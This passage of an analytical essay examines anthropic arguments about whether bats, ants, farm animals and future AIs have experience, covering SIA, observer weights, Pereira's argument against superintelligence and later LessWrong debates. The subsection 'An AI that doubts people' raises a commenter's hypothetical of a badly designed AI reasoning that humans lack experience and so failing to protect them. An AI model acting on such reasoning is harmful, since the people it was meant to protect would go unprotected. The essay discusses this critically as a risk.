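SIA weights hypotheses in proportion to their number of observers, which removes the effect completely, even with bats in the reference class. With the earlier figures of 10<sup>17</sup> bats and 10<sup>11</sup> humans, a person who starts out 99% sure that bats have experience would still be 99% sure after updating on being human.

| Step | Odds that bats have experience |
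|---|---|
| Prior | 99 to 1 |
| She exists (SIA multiplies the odds by about a million) | 99 million to 1 |
| She is human (the odds fall by the same factor) | 99 to 1 |

The cancellation is exact for any number of bats. If a hypothesis implies that there are *N* conscious beings, of whom *H* are human, the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies its probability by *N*, and learning that one is human multiplies it by *H*/*N*. The product is *H*, which is the same whether or not bats are conscious.

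Olum imagines a large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. An experimenter tosses a coin and picks ten of them at random on heads, or a thousand on tails. Everyone agrees that a volunteer who is picked should favour tails, and that learning she is in one of the first ten places brings her back to even odds. In a second version, the experimenter has guaranteed her a place whatever the coin does, so being among the first ten is evidence for heads. Alexander's argument needs the second version, because his being human counts as luck only if he was bound to exist as somebody, human or bat. Olum objects that not everyone can have such a guarantee. Heads provides only ten places, so at most nine others can be guaranteed one. When a thousand people exist, the rest must have started with different information.

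Bostrom rejects SIA because he considers its consequences unacceptable. In his best-known example, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells physicists that they needn't run an experiment to decide between two theories, because one implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore already a trillion times more likely. The middle row of the table shows the same excess for bats, with a person's existence making her nearly certain that bats feel. It does no harm there, since anyone who reasons about bats knows whether she is one. Lacki also rejects SIA, but he considers the doomsday argument presumptuous in the opposite direction, because its user becomes extremely confident, without ever looking, that distant observers do not exist. In his own approach, bare facts about which observer one is do not directly count for or against physical theories, so he needs no second adjustment to cancel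 the first.

### Brains, complexity and the doomsday argument

Even if none of these objections succeeds and the Bayes factor of a million stands, it still has to be weighed against what people know about animals. One commenter noted that Alexander could have used nearly the same argument to show that rocks lack experience, and that bats differ from rocks in having brains somewhat like ours. The commenter thought very small pieces of evidence were enough to overwhelm anthropic arguments.

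That is too optimistic when the evidence has to offset a factor of a million from the bats' numbers. If a test of bat consciousness has a 1% chance of a false positive, a positive result multiplies the odds that bats are conscious by at most 100. It would take three independent tests like this to offset the factor of a million. Similarities between brains are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the same uncertain assumption that similar brains produce similar experience.

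Another commenter appealed to simplicity. On a common view of probability, each extra bit of information (one yes-or-no choice) needed to state a theory halves its prior probability. A theory on which humans are conscious but other animals with complex brains are not has to specify where the line falls. If that takes 20 extra bits, its prior falls by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, which almost exactly offsets the effect of the number of bats. Offsetting ten billion insects for each human would take about 33 bits. But nobody knows how to count these bits. "Only beings with language have experience" is a short sentence, and a theory that includes bats and excludes thermostats also has to draw a line somewhere. The calculation therefore shows that a little extra complexity would be enough to neutralise the argument, but it doesn't show that the human-only theory is more complex.

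Hardly anyone questioned that animals outnumber humans, but one commenter suggested that most human lives might take place in detailed simulations of history, in which the animals are simulated too crudely to feel anything. Real bats could then have experience, and it would still be unsurprising to be human.

The last objection concerns the doomsday argument, from which Alexander borrowed his method. A commenter observed that counting animals as observers makes it less surprising to live so early in human history, which greatly weakens the doomsday argument. If only humans count, living this early favours a total of 200 billion people over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000. Adding 10<sup>17</sup> past bats to both totals reduces that factor to about 1.002. Bostrom's optimist, who gave an early end to humanity a 5% chance and ended up at 98%, would now stay at 5%.

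The commenter also suggested that if humanity is not about to die out, our early position may be evidence that animals are conscious. Suppose that 200 trillion humans will live. If only humans have experience, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in 2,000. If bats have it too, and most of them lived in the past, then nearly all experience has already happened and an early position is expected. Living early therefore favours bat experience by a factor of about 2,000. But we are also human, and if bats have experience, the chance of being human among conscious beings so far is one in a million. Together, these facts still count against bat experience, but by a factor of about 500 instead of a million.

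## Degrees of experience and the question of machine minds

Alexander's argument counts a bat and a human as one entry each in the draw. Several commenters on his post rejected this premise. They thought that experience may come in degrees, and that a mind with more of it may be more likely to be drawn. A being's anthropic weight is how much it counts in the draw.

### How much one bat counts

Let *w* be the weight of one bat's experience, with a human's counting as 1. If *H* humans and *A* bats have lived, the chance of drawing a human is *H* / (*H* + *wA*). If a million bats have lived for every human, the Bayes factor against bats having experience of weight *w* is 1 + 1,000,000*w*. The table applies this to someone who starts out 99% sure that bats have experience of a given weight and assigns the other 1% to their having none.

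| Weight of one bat | Bayes factor against | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1/10 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/1,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2 | 98% |

Being human is strong evidence against the claim that bats count as much as people, but almost no evidence against the claim that they count for a millionth as much. One commenter preferred the weaker conclusion that being a bat involves less experience than being a human. A reader might initially assign a 90% probability to bats counting fully, 9% to their counting for a millionth as much, and 1% to their having no experience. After updating on being human, she should consider the first possibility negligible and assign 82% to faint experience and 18% to none.

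The commenter who had estimated the number of bats saw little difference between a millionth of a human's experience and no experience. Another asked whether human experience would also be little different from none if there were aliens with brains a million times as powerful as ours. Presumably the existence of such aliens would not make human pain any milder.

One commenter replied that experiences in separate heads do not add up. If a million bat brains were wired into one network, it might make sense to ask "why am I a human and not a million bats?", but a million unconnected bats have no joint experience to compare with a person's. The commenter suggested that a bat might have 10% of a human's experience, and that the other 90% might make it millions of times more probable that whoever has the experience is wondering about this question. On this view, a bat could have a tiny weight in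 the draw and still feel intense pain, so its low weight would not excuse hurting it. But weight would then mostly measure the ability to ask the question, which is close to the narrow reference class that Alexander found unsatisfying.

### Ants by the kilogram

One commenter tried to calculate weights. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes consciousness as the joint result of many brain processes, and the commenter asked how likely one of those processes was to end up in a human rather than an ant. The commenter used information as a stand-in for the number of processes and assumed that a brain with *N* neurons holds *N* log *N* units of information.

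With base-10 logarithms, an ant's 10,000 neurons hold 40,000 units of information and a human's 100 billion neurons hold 1.1 trillion, 27.5 million times as many. The commenter reckoned that a person weighs as much as 167,000 ants, so a human body holds about 165 times the information of the same mass of ants. The commenter also thought that ants had 10 to 100 times the total mass of humanity. Even then, all living humans would hold more information than all living ants.

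The body weight is wrong, however, because it implies an ant of about 0.4 grams, roughly a hundred times as heavy as a typical one. Correcting it cuts 165 to less than 2, and with the commenter's figures for total mass the ants would come out ahead. Counting ants avoids the problem, and another reader suggested a quadrillion ants and 10 billion people, or 100,000 ants per person, which puts humans ahead by 275 to 1.

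Several other assumptions matter as much. The formula *N* log *N* is a guess based on larger brains having more connections per neuron. A colony may be a fairer comparison than a single ant, and treating 1,000 ants as one network lowers the original ratio from 165 to 55. The estimate also leaves out dead ants, as the commenter acknowledged. If a quadrillion ants had been alive at any given time over the past 100 million years, with a new generation every year, a trillion ants would have lived for every human. All those ants together would have held about 36,000 times as much information as all the humans who have lived.

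Under the formula, an animal needs only about 200,000 neurons to count for a millionth as much as a human. A honeybee has more than that and a bat has many times more, so being human would still be substantial evidence against bat experience.

It is also unclear what the draw would pick. If weight depends on units of information, a random draw picks a unit, but a person is not a unit. One reader objected that she would rather be all the information in her head, and the commenter replied that in that case she could not ask about the odds of having been an ant. Much later, another reader proposed weighting by individuality, so that thousands of ants in a hive, or thousands of very similar rats, might count for less than the same number of people.

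Weights of this sort are older than Alexander's post. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Wei Dai discussed with Hal Finney why Finney was himself and not some bug-eyed alien. Dai answered that Finney might have a larger "measure", which acts as a weight. But Dai thought this could only explain what Finney already knew, not support any new conclusion, just as a card player who has seen her hand gains nothing by thinking about how the dealer shuffled. If Dai is right, Alexander can use the scarcity of animal experience to explain why he is human, but he can't infer the scarcity from being human. Finney saw less of a difference between explaining and predicting, since the same hypothesis could explain what we know and also make a successful new prediction.

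### An AI that doubts people

A commenter on Alexander's post warned that a badly designed AI might use the same reasoning to conclude that it is not like anything to be a human. The commenter had already listed this as a risk on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. An AI told to protect every being with experience might then fail to protect the humans its designers had in mind.

The danger that a conscious machine will conclude people lack experience depends on how rare such machines are. Suppose there is one among 8 billion people, and it counts only minds alive today. Its chance of being the machine is about one in 8 billion if people have experience and 1 if they don't, so the Bayes factor against human experience is about 8 billion. If there were instead a thousand conscious machines for every person, a random draw would almost certainly produce a machine even if people have experience,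 and the factor would fall to 1.001. Since the self-sampling assumption counts future members of the reference class, even the first machine would have little reason to doubt that people have experience if it expected a great many successors.

Limiting the reference class to beings that can reason about their own existence blocks the argument that bats lack experience, but it does not help here. People are in that class, so the machine's argument that they lack experience still works. People can also still make the argument about machines, since language models can already state Alexander's argument. If a thousand machines able to do so will exist for every human, then a person who finds herself human has a Bayes factor of about 1,000 against the machines having experience, even after she excludes every bat and insect.

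She could avoid this by including in her reference class anything that can state the argument, whether or not it has experience. That class would include machines, so her being human would be evidence only that there will be few of them. She could instead include only beings that know they have experience, but then she would have to determine whether machines have experience before she knew whether they belonged in the class.

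### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) starts from the same puzzle as Alexander. Alexander doubted that animals are conscious, but Pereira keeps them in the reference class and drops the premise that all minds count equally. Pereira cites Bostrom and Leslie, but not Alexander.

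Bostrom counts by observer-moments, which already gives an 80-year life more weight than a mind that lasts a second. In a footnote, he wondered whether clearer or more intense moments should also count for more. Pereira turns this into a rule, the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which weights each moment by how much experience it contains. He compares this to the surface of the Earth, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. The rule also avoids an abrupt jump from no weight to full weight, because a creature with a trace of consciousness gets only a trace of weight. Pereira suggests measuring experience with something like Φ, integrated information theory's measure of how conscious a system is.

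He then considers AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, and argues as follows:

1. If anyone creates one such AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will have most of the experience that ever exists.
3. We should expect our own minds to be fairly typical of experience as a whole, so such AIs probably do not have most of it.
4. Therefore we will probably not create any.

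The argument doesn't establish what the obstacle would be. Humanity might destroy itself first, or the technology might be harder than people think. Pereira applies the conclusion to intelligent species everywhere because his reference class covers all of space and time.

Alexander spends longest on the objection that future computers might mostly run simulations full of human-like people, which would keep minds like ours typical. He replies that a computer cannot simulate, in real time, anything as complex as the world that contains it, so each layer of simulation has fewer resources than the one above. He admits that programmers could put most of the computing power into the minds and little into their surroundings, but he thinks those minds would then live in an impoverished world, unlike ours.

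Pereira also admits that we don't know whether human experience outweighs that of all other animals combined, and this matters more to his argument than he acknowledges. Suppose superintelligent AIs would have a thousand times as much experience as humans. If animals have a negligible share, then our being human is evidence against such AIs ever existing, by a factor of about 1,000. If animals also have a thousand times as much experience as humans, the factor is only about 2, because human experience would be a tiny share of the total even without the AIs.

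The weakest step is the assumption that superintelligent AIs would have experience. Pereira defends it against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. He replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, and that Searle allows that a machine built like a brain could be conscious. These replies show at most that a superintelligent AI could be conscious. If such AIs were unconscious, finding oneself human would be no evidence against a future full of them.

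Suppose a reader gives a 10% probability to superintelligent AIs never existing, 45% to conscious ones with a million times humanity's experience, and 45% to unconscious ones. Updating on being human practically rules out the conscious ones, but the probability that superintelligent AIs will exist only falls from 90% to 82%. She has learned something about machine experience but very little about the future of technology. To reach Pereira's conclusion, she has to be nearly sure beforehand that the AIs would be conscious. If she starts with 89% for conscious AIs and 1% for unconscious ones, the probability that superintelligent AIs will exist falls from 90% to 9%.

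### Later debates about other minds

LessWrong posts continued to discuss bats, but usually without Alexander's argument. Armstrong (2014), in *Other minds and bats*, imagined a "vampire" who claims to know what it is like to be both a human and a bat, and asked how anyone could check. The vampire might be unable to put bat experience into words. Transplanting its brain into a bat's body would show whether it could behave like a bat, but an expert on bat behaviour might be able to do that without knowing how anything felt. Armstrong proposed looking at where the vampire's knowledge came from. If it had studied only bats' brains, had never seen a living bat or a photograph of one, and still flew and hunted correctly, the best explanation would be that it knew what being a bat is like.

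Armstrong credits a role-playing post by Yvain. This is almost certainly *King Under the Mountain*, the log of a comic philosophical adventure in which Thomas Nagel, now a vampire lord, sings that he finally knows what it is like to be a bat. Alexander's documented influence on the vampire test therefore comes from a joke about Nagel rather than from the 2010 argument. Armstrong takes it for granted that bats have experience.

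In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Bensinger (2021) came closer to Alexander's conclusion by a different argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had criticised people who worried that chickens suffer but did not worry about GPT-3, a language model. Bensinger thought both cases were uncertain, because chickens are related to us, GPT-3 was more like a human in some of its abilities, and nobody understood consciousness well enough to be confident about either. In the comments, he put the chance that chickens have minds like ours in the relevant way at between 10% and 40%.

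Bensinger compared consciousness to a piston steam engine, which needs many parts in the right arrangement. There is no smooth series of slightly less engine-like objects leading down to a rock. If consciousness is like that, a fairly sharp break between human and animal nervous systems, which Alexander thought awkward for materialists, would be less surprising. It would also be wrong to assume that every simpler brain has proportionately less experience. Bensinger's critics in the comments expected something more gradual. His argument rests on how complicated the mechanism is, and its resemblance to Alexander's isn't evidence that he borrowed anything.

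In a LessWrong comment on how valuable a future run by AI would be, the commenter mentions an anthropic argument that experience is rare among animals. The commenter admits not knowing how to think about it clearly, but still gives better than even odds that many mammals have some sort of inner life. The commenter estimates that factory farms contain about 100 billion years of animal life every year, so an even chance that the animals have experiences means an expected 50 billion years of experience. Reducing that figure to the scale of history's worst atrocities would require confidence, at odds of about 100,000 to 1, that livestock feel nothing.

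Alexander's argument doesn't go that far, even if it is accepted in full. Cucu's figure is 620 births of farmed mammals and birds for every human birth. Using that figure, someone who started at even odds that these animals have experience would end up at about 620 to 1 against, which still leaves an expected 160 million years of experience in factory farms every year. The commenter does not say where the anthropic argument came from, so the comment can't be counted as derived from the 2010 post.

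Alexander returned to the subject in November 2025 with *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*. It discusses *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a 2025 paper by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. His main complaint was that the paper relies on theories that seem better at explaining how information becomes available for reasoning and speech than why there is anything it is like to have it. This is Nagel's distinction again, but Alexander does not use the argument from being human in the essay.

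Butlin, Long and colleagues take the leading scientific theories of consciousness, work out what each would require of a machine, and check whether a given system is built that way. One such requirement is a workspace that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. Researchers give less weight to what a chatbot says about its own feelings, because the model has learned from countless human descriptions of experience. Armstrong's distrust of a vampire who had studied bat behaviour rests on much the same reason. Others doubt that the right design would be enough. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for arguing that consciousness is inseparable from biological life, according to *Only what is alive can be conscious*, an article on the award. Both sides argue from what machines are made of and how they work, not from the number of humans or machines in the world.
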